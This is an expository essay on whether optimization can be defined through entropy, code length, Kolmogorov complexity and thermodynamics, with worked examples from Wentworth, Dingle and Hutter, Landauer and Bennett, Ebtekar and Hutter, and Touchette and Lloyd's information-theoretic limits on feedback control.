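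Some goals require entropy to rise. Card players, for example, want a shuffled deck. A new deck comes in a known order, so its Shannon entropy is zero. After a thorough shuffle, all 52! orders are equally likely, and the entropy is 225.6 bits.

A person can also achieve some goals without any change in entropy. Suppose someone knows that a row of 100 coins all show tails and turns each one over. The entropy is zero before and after, although the result has an optimization power of 100 bits if more heads are better. A defender of the entropy definition could say that we should consider every row the person might have faced. If she would have turned any row into all heads, the entropy over those rows falls by 100 bits.

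That defence works for her but not for every useful tool. A machine that turns over every coin in the tray never reduces the entropy, because rows that differ beforehand still differ afterwards. Yet it is the right machine for someone who knows that the coins all show tails and wants heads.

Dovetail now defines an optimizing system as one whose trajectory moves up a given ordering of states. If each state has a probability, changes in the state can be measured in bits of surprisal. This definition works for the coins and the robot, but it again requires a ranking. The group's page *Defining optimization* still lists the search for an exact definition as one of its core research problems.

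### Turning a utility function into a code

Another repair keeps the idea of compression but chooses the code in advance. *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (Wentworth, 2021) shows how to build such a code from any utility function. If people want a house, the code gives shorter codewords to states of the world that contain a house than to states with piles of lumber. Builders then shorten the description of the world *in that code*.

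Suppose there are three possible states, A, B and C, with utilities of 0, 1 and 2. We give each state x a weight of 2^u(x), where u(x) is its utility. The weights are 1, 2 and 4, which add up to 7, so dividing by 7 produces the probabilities 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7. The best code for this distribution, q, has codewords of length −log2 q(x), ignoring rounding:

- A takes log2 7, or 2.81 bits.
- B takes 1.81 bits.
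- C takes 0.81 bits.

Each extra unit of utility shortens the codeword by one bit. For any finite set of states, if Z is the sum of the weights, then

−log2 q(x) = log2 Z − u(x).

An action leads to a distribution p over the states. If we average both sides over p, the left side becomes the cross-entropy of p with respect to q, and the right side becomes log2 Z minus the expected utility. Z doesn't depend on the action, so the action with the highest expected utility is the one with the lowest cross-entropy. We can also translate in reverse, by starting with any code and defining the utility of a state as minus the length of its codeword.

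Cross-entropy is the entropy of p plus its relative entropy with respect to q, the distribution built into the code. The table shows both parts, in bits, for several actions:

| What the action leads to | Expected utility | Entropy | Relative entropy | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0 | 0 | 2.81 | 2.81 |
| Always B | 1 | 0 | 1.81 | 1.81 |
| Always C | 2 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| A or C, equally likely | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 1.81 |
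| A, B or C, equally likely | 1 | 1.58 | 0.22 | 1.81 |
| A, B and C with probabilities 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7 | 1.43 | 1.38 | 0 | 1.38 |

Plain entropy is the same whether the outcome is always the worst state or always the best. It leaves out the relative entropy, the only part that depends on the goal.

But relative entropy isn't enough by itself either. The last action matches the code's distribution, q, perfectly and still has a lower expected utility than always getting C. A person with these preferences would therefore rather have C every time than have the world look like q.

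### Holding the entropy fixed

Wentworth notes that the two parts are easier to separate when nothing can reduce the entropy. Only the relative entropy then varies, so the best action is the one that brings the world closest to q. He also gives a way to make the entropy constant. If a person can either toss a coin or roll a die to decide what happens, we can describe the world as if both always happened and the person only chose which result to use.

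To apply the trick to the table, suppose the choice is between always getting B and letting a coin toss decide between A and C. Both options have an expected utility of 1, but their relative entropies are 1.81 and 0.81 bits. Now suppose the coin is tossed whichever option is chosen, and we include the result in the state of the world, using a code that treats heads and tails alike. Both options then have one bit of entropy and a relative entropy of 1.81 bits. Always getting C also has one bit of entropy, but its relative entropy is 0.81 bits, so relative entropy alone now puts the actions in the right order.

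After this change of description, the better action no longer has lower entropy than the worse one. All the uncertainty is in the recorded coin toss, which no action affects, and optimization consists entirely in how the result depends on the toss.

The same method can describe the shuffled deck, as long as the state of the world includes what the players know. If utility depended only on the order of the cards, no shuffle could do better than arranging them in the best order. Suppose instead that a state is worth 10 if no player knows the order and 0 if any player does. Shuffling then raises the entropy by 225.6 bits but lowers the relative entropy by 235.6, so the cross-entropy falls by 10 bits.

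A reviewer of Wentworth's post used it to think about *predictive processing*, the theory that brains work mainly by predicting what they will perceive. An old puzzle for the theory is why people don't sit in a dark room if they want the world to be predictable. Minimizing entropy would favour the dark room, but minimizing cross-entropy doesn't if the code has short codewords for meals and company and a very long one for sitting alone in the dark. The reviewer wasn't sure whether to believe this answer, and it does seem to build the preferences into the code without explaining them.

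The reviewer also noted that Wentworth assumes, without saying so, that the world has finitely many states. If infinitely many states are equally good, the sum of the weights is infinite and there is no distribution q. The same happens if utility is the number of pounds in a bank account with no upper limit. For a person who wants to owe as little as possible, with a utility of minus the number of pounds owed, q exists because the weights 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on add up to 2. The requirement that the sum be finite is a form of Kraft's inequality, since even an infinite code can have only a few short codewords.

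### A variable whose entropy is the goal

One can also do the opposite of Wentworth's trick and express the whole goal as entropy, provided the utility function has an upper limit. Suppose that after the action, a machine measures the state and tosses some fair coins: two if the state is A, one if it is B and none if it is C. The number of tosses is the highest possible utility minus the utility achieved. For a utility of 1.3, the machine would need 0.7 bits of randomness, which it could get from a single coin that lands heads 19 per cent of the time.

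For someone who knows the state, the average remaining uncertainty about the tosses is 2 minus the expected utility, so maximizing expected utility is the same as minimizing this entropy. A person who cares only about reaching C can correctly describe their goal as making the coins as predictable as possible.

Minimizing the entropy of the state and the tosses together can lead to the wrong choice. For example, a gamble that leads to C 60 per cent of the time and to A otherwise is better than always getting B, with an expected utility of 1.2 against 1. The uncertainty about the tosses, given the state, is 0.8 bits for the gamble and one bit for B, so minimizing it alone correctly favours the gamble. But the gamble also makes the state uncertain, which adds 0.97 bits. Its total is then 1.77 bits, against one bit for B, so minimizing the total favours B. To correct this, each state's utility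 would have to depend on the state's probability, which the action changes.

### Explanation or new label?

The same person, with the same preferences and available actions, can thus be described with an entropy that never changes or with an entropy whose fall is the entire goal. So it is hard to maintain that optimization *is* a fall in entropy unless we say which variable's entropy we mean and why we chose that variable.

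Wentworth's definition seems to relabel the goal. It covers every utility function on a finite set of states, including the utility function of someone who wants one particular jumbled row of coins, so we can't use it to determine which systems have goals or what those goals are. Robin Hanson complained that we can explain any behaviour by choosing suitable preferences, and the same complaint applies to choosing suitable codes.

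The number of bits measures how much more we value the final state than the initial one, so it doesn't measure how much the possibilities have narrowed, either. Suppose a ball is equally likely to start on any of the 1,024 patches and rolls to the lowest one. If the lowest patch is worth 20 and the others nothing, the average description length falls by almost exactly 20 bits. If the lowest patch is worth 10, it falls by only about 10 bits, although the ball does the same thing.

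Wentworth acknowledges the equivalence and tells readers who find the idea obvious that they have probably understood it. He hopes to give the utility function some meaning of its own, as a picture of what the world should look like, and to work towards foundations for agency that use only information theory. He also expects links with thermodynamics. He leaves all this to future work, and the post doesn't derive any new prediction. It does explain why the entropy definition appeals to people. In examples such as the house, the process both makes the result more predictable and brings it closer to what somebody wants, so people can easily mistake the first change for the second.

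### Are the best solutions simple?

Shannon entropy needs a distribution, but people often want to judge whether a single finished object was optimized. A natural guess is that optimized objects have low Kolmogorov complexity. Dingle and Hutter (2026), in *Simplicity and Complexity in Combinatorial Optimization*, work out when this is true.

Their argument describes a solution by its place in a ranking. A program can generate all the candidates of a given size n, score each of them, sort them from best to worst and print the one in place r. The complexity of that candidate, x, is therefore limited:

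K(x | n) ≤ K(set of candidates | n) + K(scoring rule | n) + K(r | n) + a constant.

The best candidate has r = 1, which takes almost no information to specify. So if the set and the scoring rule are both simple, the best candidate must be simple too.

The first condition holds more often than one might expect, because the set of *all* objects of some kind usually has a very short description. Dingle and Hutter mention the library in a story by Jorge Luis Borges, which contains every possible 410-page book. A few lines of code could generate the whole library, although almost any single book would take hundreds of pages to specify.

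If we rank rows of coins by their number of heads, both conditions hold, and the best row is all heads. Folded RNA is a less obvious example. If we score each fold by the number of RNA sequences that adopt it, the highest-scoring fold is the simplest possible structure, a strand with no bonds between its letters.

The bound also applies to outcomes that are good but not perfect. If all rows of n coins are equally likely, a row with an optimization power of m bits is among the best 2^(n−m), so specifying its place among them takes about n − m bits. Each bit of optimization therefore lowers the upper bound on the row's complexity by about one bit, provided that the ranking is simple. With a million coins, getting at least 900,000 heads takes about 531,000 bits of optimization and lowers the upper bound to about 469,000 bits. Most rows with that many heads have a complexity close to this bound,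 so a heavily optimized row can still be very complex.

Low complexity doesn't imply a high rank, because the same argument applies to the bottom of the ranking. The worst row, all tails, is as simple as the best. Low complexity can suggest that a state is extreme in some respect, but it doesn't show in which direction, or whether anybody cares about that respect.

If the goal is complicated, the best solution usually is too. For example, if a row of coins is scored by how closely it matches a jumbled row on a card, the best row is the jumbled one. Dingle and Hutter also consider assigning n people to n jobs, given a rating for each person in each job. If the ratings are random, the best assignment of 52 people to 52 jobs typically takes about 226 bits to describe, the same as the order of a shuffled deck of cards.

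Sometimes the details of a complicated goal don't affect which arrangement is best. Suppose each pair of particles in a material adds its own random positive number to the score when both particles are in state 1. Writing down all these numbers would take a lot of information, but the score is highest when every particle is in state 1.

*Optima and Simplicity in Nature* (2022) had already pointed out that a best solution with a short program needn't look simple. For example, if the target were the first million binary digits of π, the best solution would look jumbled. Dingle and Hutter think such cases are probably rare in physics, because the usual scoring rules in physics, such as energy, are unlikely to contain the steps needed to compute a disguised pattern.

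They suggest using the connection to search for solutions. Someone who tries rows of 100 coins at random needs about 2^100 attempts, on average, to find the best one. Someone who instead runs random programs and tries the rows they print needs only about 2^60 attempts if the shortest program for the best row has 60 bits. If the best row has no short program, the search takes longer than random guessing by only a constant factor. These figures leave out the time needed to generate the attempts. The method also can't be carried out exactly, because Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable.

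### Between order and randomness

Most things that people work hard to make, such as houses and novels, are more complex than a row of coins that all show heads but less complex than a random jumble of the same size. *A Unified Discrete and Continuous Theory of Core-Halo Complexity Maximizers* (2026) argues that a good measure of complexity should be zero for both perfect order and complete randomness, and that Kolmogorov complexity fails this test because it is highest for random strings.

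One measure that passes, LMC complexity, multiplies the Shannon entropy of a distribution by its distance from the distribution in which all outcomes are equally likely. A coin that always lands heads scores zero because its entropy is zero, and a fair coin scores zero because its distance from that distribution is zero. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten gets the same positive score as one that lands tails nine times in ten, so this measure is no better than entropy at identifying a goal.

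In *The First Law of Complexodynamics* (2011), Scott Aaronson looks for a measure that applies to single states. He begins with a question the physicist Sean Carroll asked about a cup of coffee with milk. The milk and coffee start in separate layers and end up evenly mixed. Entropy rises the whole time, but the cup looks most complicated during the mixing, when tendrils of milk run through the coffee.

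Sophistication, the complexity of the simplest set in which a string is a typical member, does not distinguish the tendrils from simple or random strings. Aaronson shows that it is low for all three. The set of all states that the cup could be in after t steps of mixing has a short description, consisting of the starting state, the mixing rule and t. After a billion steps, t takes about 30 bits. The actual state is nearly always a typical member of that set, in which case its sophistication is at most a few dozen bits plus a constant.

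Aaronson's remedy limits computing time in two places. The program that generates members of the set must be fast, and so must any program that tries to pick out the actual state from the set. A fast program can't simulate a billion steps of mixing, so it has to describe the irregular edges of the tendrils directly, which may take many bits. He conjectured that this measure is small at first, large in the middle and small again at the end, but he had no proof and wrote that he didn't know where to begin. Finzi and colleagues' epiplexity also relies on a time limit but applies to a source of data rather than a single state.

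Carroll, replying to the post, preferred to measure the Kolmogorov complexity of the cup's macrostate, since nobody looking at coffee can record the position of every molecule. He also conceded that an undisturbed cup would probably mix evenly without becoming very complicated; he had stirred the milk with a spoon for his picture.

Structure wouldn't be a test for optimization even if Aaronson's conjecture were proved. The tendrils of milk have plenty of structure without serving anyone's purpose, and a row of 100 heads may be exactly what someone wanted even though it has almost no structure.

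## The physical cost of optimization: heat, memory and information

An optimizer and everything it acts on are made of matter, which follows reversible laws. These laws limit what even a perfectly skilled optimizer can do.

Reversible laws never merge two states of a closed system into one, as we saw with the counter on four squares. A reversible rule can therefore leave an isolated coin as it is or turn it over, but it cannot set the coin to heads regardless of its starting face. Ebtekar and Hutter also allow a random choice between these two options, but this can never make the coin more predictable.

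The same is true of a sealed room full of people and machinery. If the room could have started in any of a trillion microstates, it has a trillion possible final microstates. An optimizer can reduce the number of possible states in one part of the room, but the rest of the room must then vary enough that each starting microstate still leads to a different final one.

When a ball rolls to the lowest of 1,024 patches in a valley, information about where it started remains in the motion of the ground and air molecules that friction has warmed. A one-kilogram ball that descends one metre releases 9.8 joules of heat, which at 300 kelvin adds about 3.4 × 10^21 bits of entropy to the surroundings, far more than the ten bits by which the ball's own entropy falls.

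### Maxwell's demon and Szilard's engine

In 1867 the physicist James Clerk Maxwell imagined a tiny being, later called a demon, that seemed to break the second law of thermodynamics. In the version Daniel C describes, the demon controls a small door in a wall that divides a box of gas. It opens the door to molecules coming from the left and closes it to those coming from the right, until all the gas is on the right.

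If the box holds a mole of gas, the demon has halved its volume without compressing it, and the gas's entropy has fallen by 5.76 J/K, or one bit per molecule. The gas could now do 1,729 joules of work at 300 kelvin by pushing a piston, and then the demon could start again.

A molecule that ends on the right either started there or came through the door, and the final state of the gas doesn't show which. Under reversible laws, this information must still exist somewhere else in the system, and the only candidate is the demon's memory. That memory needs at least one bit per molecule, which for the whole gas would fill about 75 billion one-terabyte drives.

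In 1929 the physicist Leo Szilard reduced the problem to one molecule. The demon slides a partition into the middle of the box and checks which side the molecule is on. It then lets the molecule push the partition towards the empty side, while heat flows in from the surroundings. At 300 kelvin this yields at most 2.87 × 10^-21 joules of work, which is also each molecule's share of the 1,729 joules. Szilard saw that the demon has to acquire information, and for decades many physicists thought that the measurement must produce the missing entropy.

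In 1961, Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, pointed to a different step, the clearing of memory. Clearing a bit means resetting it to 0 whether it held 0 or 1. This merges two possible states of the memory into one, so the surroundings must absorb heat to make up for the lost entropy. *Landauer's principle* sets the minimum heat at kT ln 2 per erased bit, or 2.87 × 10^-21 joules at 300 kelvin.

Charles Bennett, also at IBM, completed the argument in 1982. Measurement can be reversible, because a blank memory that copies "left" or "right" goes from two possible joint states to two others. But once the molecule has pushed the partition aside, the memory still holds an old result, and the demon must erase it before the next cycle. The minimum cost of erasing it equals the most work the cycle can yield. The table follows an ideal cycle in bits, where "shared" is the mutual information between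 memory and molecule:

| Stage | Molecule's side | Memory | Shared | Change in surroundings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partition in place | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Demon has looked | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Molecule has done its work | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Demon has erased its memory | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The total counts the shared information only once. It never falls, even halfway through the cycle.

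### Testing and interpreting Landauer's bound

In 2012 Antoine Bérut and colleagues tested the bound with a silica bead about two micrometres wide. A laser created two neighbouring traps in water, and the bead stored a bit by sitting in one or the other. To erase the bit, they lowered the barrier between the traps, pushed the bead towards one side and raised the barrier again. The more slowly they did this, the closer the average heat came to the bound of kT ln 2, or about 0.69 kT. In 2014 Yonggun Jun, Momčilo Gavrilov and John Bechhoefer measured about 0.71 kT for very slow erasure in a similar system. The bound applies to the average because the water jostles the bead at random, so single runs can release less heat.

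Under the principle, destroying a stored value does not always require releasing heat. Ebtekar and Hutter give the example of a memory that replaces its contents with a fresh random value at every step. Each step destroys the old value but leaves the memory as disordered as before, so the step need not release any heat.

The heat released by erasing memory can sometimes be recovered. A memory full of zeros can absorb entropy from its surroundings, cooling them as it fills with random digits. If it later returns that entropy reversibly, the whole cycle releases no net heat. In the long run, a computer's energy use therefore depends on how much entropy it produces irreversibly, not on how many bits it clears.

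If a million bits of memory hold the digits of the square root of 2, erasing them as if they were random, ignoring how they were produced, releases at least 2.9 × 10^-15 joules of heat. A *reversible computer*, which never discards information as it runs, could instead clear them by reversing the calculation that produced them, which in principle releases almost no heat.

Solving an unknown scramble of a Rubik's Cube removes 65.2 bits of uncertainty. Unless some record of the scramble remains, this must release at least 1.9 × 10^-19 joules of heat at 300 kelvin. Lifting a 100-gram cube by one centimetre takes about 0.01 joules, roughly 5 × 10^16 times as much. The bound is therefore almost useless for estimating the effort of solving the cube. It is the same for a beginner who needs an hour and a robot that needs a second, and it drops to zero for someone who watched the scrambling and undoes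 each turn in reverse order.

Landauer's bound also does not measure how much thinking a problem takes, because it does not depend on the number of steps. A subtraction is far easier than the puzzle with the logical formula, but in both cases the question determines the answer, so a reversible computer could in principle find the answer and keep it with no minimum release of heat.

### Heat, memory and shared information

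Daniel C distinguishes three ways for an optimizer to lower the entropy of one part of the world without lowering the total. It can release heat into the environment, as a freezer does. It can store the disorder in its own memory, as Maxwell's demon does. Or it can use information it already shares with the thing it is optimizing.

If a coin's face has been copied, the coin can be set to heads reversibly. Suppose a fair coin has landed and a second coin, the copy, shows the same face. The rule is to turn over the first coin if the copy shows tails. If both coins show heads, neither changes, and if both show tails, the first becomes heads while the copy stays tails. The first coin always ends up heads, but the rule is reversible because the two possible starting states of the pair lead to different final states.

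Before the reset, the coin and the copy have one bit of entropy each and share one bit, so the pair has 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit. Afterwards the coin has none and the copy still has one, so the coin has lost a bit of entropy without anything else gaining one. This works only once, because the copy no longer contains any information about the coin. Resetting the copy too would merge the two remaining states and release heat.

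The copy had to be made at some point, and if the optimizer made it by looking at the coin, it used up one bit of its blank memory then. As Daniel C points out, looking at the coin and then resetting it is what Maxwell's demon does. Relying on shared information therefore seems to move the use of blank memory to an earlier time rather than avoid it. Ebtekar and Hutter note that, apart from small fluctuations, two systems can't gain mutual information without interacting, and that any they have now comes from a common cause in the past.

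Shared information is also easy to waste. If somebody knocks the table and the first coin lands at random, the coin and its copy each still have one bit of entropy, but they now match only by chance, so the pair's entropy has risen from one bit to two. The same happens if somebody overwrites the copy with a random face.

For the full demon, Ebtekar and Hutter write the steps as

(0, x) → (x, x) → (x, 0),

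where the first entry is the demon's memory and the second is the system. The pair's Kolmogorov complexity stays close to K(x) throughout. A final step to (0, 0) would have to work for every x, which makes it irreversible, or be built for one particular x, in which case its own description contains the missing information. If the demon measures only part of x, the system can lose at most as many bits as the measurement revealed about it.

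This analysis treats the memory and the gas as parts of a single state, so it needs no separate definition of entropy for information. It also accounts for an observer's knowledge. Daniel C argues that if an observer learns what is in the demon's memory, the demon's capacity seems to grow, because the observer could now help to clear the memory. The observer's brain now shares information with the memory, and that shared information is a physical resource, like the copy of the coin.

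### Compressible strings as fuel

A demon with a million blank bits of memory can remove at most a million bits of entropy from a gas before it has to erase something. But if its record of the gas contains a pattern, the demon can compress the record to free some memory. Daniel C says compression can also reduce waste heat if it happens before the disorder spreads into the surroundings and its pattern is lost.

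Ebtekar and Hutter turn this into a model of an engine. The model contains only strings of characters and reversible operations on them, with no energy or heat. The engine's memory holds 20 six-bit characters, or 120 bits. At the start, five characters are random and the other fifteen are zeros, which serve as blank space. Ebtekar and Hutter call the three stages of each cycle burning, eating and digesting.

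In the burning stage, the engine swaps twelve zeros for twelve random characters in its environment. The cleared space can then hold something useful, such as a copy of an organism's genome. The engine now has seventeen random characters and three zeros. It eats by swapping the seventeen characters for a nearby string of the same length, "YummyAlphabetSoup". Finally, it digests the string by compressing it to five characters, which restores the fifteen zeros.

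Every stage is reversible, including the compression, since one can always decompress the result. The engine is ready for another cycle. Its environment has gained a genome, but seventeen random characters have replaced the soup. The engine used up the string's compressibility, which is the difference between its length and its Kolmogorov complexity. Here, compression gave the engine twelve zeros, or 72 blank bits. Bennett's magnet-based method could use these bits to turn heat at 300 kelvin into at most 2.1 × 10^-19 joules of work.

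Healing, repair and error correction all turn many bad states into a few good ones. An organism with enough zeros can do any of them reversibly by moving the disorder into those zeros. In the model, optimization can therefore continue as long as the environment supplies patterns.

The engine can also fail. A compression method that shortens some strings must lengthen others, so compressing a string with no pattern may use up zeros instead of creating them. Ebtekar and Hutter describe an engine as having "starved to death" when it meets too many such strings and runs out of blank space.

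Kolmogorov complexity sets only an optimistic limit on the gain, because an engine with a fixed compression method can use only the patterns that method detects. Ebtekar and Hutter leave comparisons with real heat engines for later work, so the model shows what reversible rules permit, but not how living things achieve it.

### What a controller gains by measuring

The limit on what a demon can achieve by measuring has a counterpart in engineering. An *open-loop*, or blind, controller acts without regard to the state of the system, like a hand brake. A *closed-loop* controller measures the system first and lets its action depend on the result. Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a limit on the advantage of measuring:

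entropy reduction with feedback ≤ best blind reduction + I(X; C).

Here X is the system's starting state, C is the controller's state, and I(X; C) is their mutual information. Each bit of information the controller has about X can therefore reduce the system's entropy by at most one bit beyond the most that blind control can achieve.

*Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (Touchette and Lloyd, 2004) gives a second, short proof. Once the controller has a reading, it chooses an action just as a blind controller would, except that the reading has narrowed the range of likely states. For each reading, the action can therefore lower the remaining entropy by at most the largest reduction a blind controller can achieve. Averaged over all readings, the entropy remaining before the action is H(X) − I(X; C). Anyone who doesn't know the reading is at least as uncertain about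 the final state as someone who does, so the inequality follows.

Suppose a coin is fair and the controller can only leave it or turn it over. A controller that can't see the coin can't reduce the coin's entropy. If the controller reads the coin with a 10 per cent chance of error, the reading carries 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits of information. The controller turns the coin over whenever the reading is tails, so the coin ends up heads nine times in ten. The coin's entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.469 bits, a reduction of 0.531 bits, which is the maximum the theorem allows.

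The reading still occupies memory. Since heads and tails are equally likely readings, clearing the record releases at least 2.87 × 10^-21 joules of heat at 300 kelvin. Because the sensor is noisy, the coin's lower entropy can yield at most 0.531 times that much energy, or 1.52 × 10^-21 joules.

A controller can't always use the information it gains to reduce entropy. Suppose the same sensor reads a coin that already lands heads nine times in ten. The reading supplies 0.211 bits. After a reading of heads, the coin is best left alone. After a reading of tails, the coin is equally likely to be heads or tails, so turning it over makes no difference.

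How much a controller reduces an object's entropy also depends on how it uses its information. Suppose a controller moves an object toward a target point, and both the object's position and the sensor's error follow bell curves. If the position's variance is three times that of the error, the reading provides one bit of information about the position. Touchette and Lloyd show that moving the object back by the full measured distance then reduces its entropy by only 0.79 bits, because the correction passes the sensor's error on to the object. Moving it back by three-quarters of that distance reduces its entropy by the full bit.

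When uncertainty about a chaotic system doubles at every step, a controller that can't prevent the doubling needs at least one bit of new information per step to offset it. Touchette and Lloyd simulated a chaotic equation with a variable that does not stay near an unstable value on its own. Small corrections based on measurements kept it there for a hundred steps, and the chaos returned as soon as the corrections stopped.

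The theorem also works in reverse. If a controller reduces a system's entropy by more than the best blind control could, the mutual information between its actions and the system's starting state must be at least as large as the excess. *Proof Explained*, a post that goes through the theorem, uses it this way to infer what a successful policy must contain. You can make this inference without knowing how the controller works, but it can't identify a goal because it starts from a fall in entropy.

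### How much can one observed bit unlock?

John Wentworth asked how many bits of optimization a system can gain by observing one bit. He defined optimization here as the ability to steer towards an arbitrary goal. The system receives a random goal, and its score is how many bits of information the outcome contains about that goal. He conjectured that each observed bit raises the highest possible score by at most one bit.

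The conjecture holds in the simplest case. A fair coin is flipped and hidden, and we can either leave it or turn it over. Without looking, we can't change the odds of heads. After looking, we can produce heads or tails as instructed, so observing one bit raises the score from zero to one.

But the conjecture is false in general, because a system can work like a lock that opens only with the right key. Suppose a machine accepts a message of 1,001 binary digits and displays it only if the last digit matches the result of a hidden fair coin flip. Otherwise it displays zeros. Someone who has seen the coin can set the last digit correctly and always get 1,000 digits of their choice through. Someone who hasn't seen it fails half the time and gets only about 500 bits through on average. Observing one bit therefore adds about 500 bits, and this gain grows without limit as the message gets longer.

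The conjecture also fails under reversible laws. The machine can't overwrite its display, since that would destroy the old contents, but it can swap them with the message. A blogger who took up Wentworth's question designed such a lock using reversible logic gates, which swap two bits only when a third has the right value. Once the key fits, the gates can swap any number of bits, so there is still no limit. The swap leaves the total entropy unchanged.

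The lock has to exist already, though, and the person using it has to know how it works and have a message ready. Whoever built the lock arguably did most of the optimizing, but the last bit still has the same effect. Knowledge of how the world works also often takes little memory to store. For example, an instruction to swap a million pairs of bits can be hardly longer than an instruction to swap ten.

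This appears to contradict the theorem about control, under which each bit of information can reduce entropy by only one extra bit. Part of the explanation is that the theorem is about reductions in entropy, not the ability to reach an arbitrary goal. But a lock can also produce an enormous reduction in entropy. Suppose a box holds a million fair coins and has a random 50-bit password. If a controller enters the right password, the box sets all the coins to heads and releases their disorder as heat.

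A blind controller guesses the password correctly once in 2^50 attempts, so it lowers the entropy by about a billionth of a bit on average. A controller that has read the password lowers the entropy by a million bits, using only 50 bits of information. The theorem would therefore be false if its blind term were a billionth of a bit.

The term is in fact much larger. Touchette and Lloyd's first paper described it only as the largest decrease that open-loop control can achieve, but their later paper defines it as the maximum decrease over all control actions *and* all probability distributions for the starting state. One of these distributions makes a particular password certain, and a controller that always enters that password lowers the entropy by a million bits without measuring anything. The theorem therefore allows a reduction of 1,000,050 bits with feedback, so the actual reduction of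 1,000,000 bits is within the limit.

The proof needs this generous maximum because each reading gives the controller a new distribution to work with. Once the controller has read the password, for example, only one password is possible. But the maximum also makes the theorem weak for systems with locks. We can't infer from a reduction of a million bits that the controller knew anything about the box, even though it would almost certainly have failed without the password. For a coin that the controller can only leave or turn over, the blind term is zero, so any reduction shows that the controller had information.

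A newer result concerns information about how the environment works, rather than about its present state. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Information-theoretic analysis of world models in optimal reward maximizers*, consider an environment with n states, where an agent can take any of m actions in each state. The current state and the action determine the probability of each next state, and before seeing the agent's policy we treat all possible sets of these probabilities as equally likely. They prove that, for any non-constant reward, an optimal deterministic policy conveys exactly n log m bits about the environment.

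With ten states and four actions, this is 20 bits. A deterministic policy lists one action for each state, so there are 4^10 possible policies, and such a list can convey at most 20 bits. By symmetry, each policy is equally likely to be the best one before we know the environment, so learning which one is best conveys all 20 bits. Real environments are not random draws from all possible ones. If we already know that the same action is best in most states, the optimal policy conveys fewer bits.
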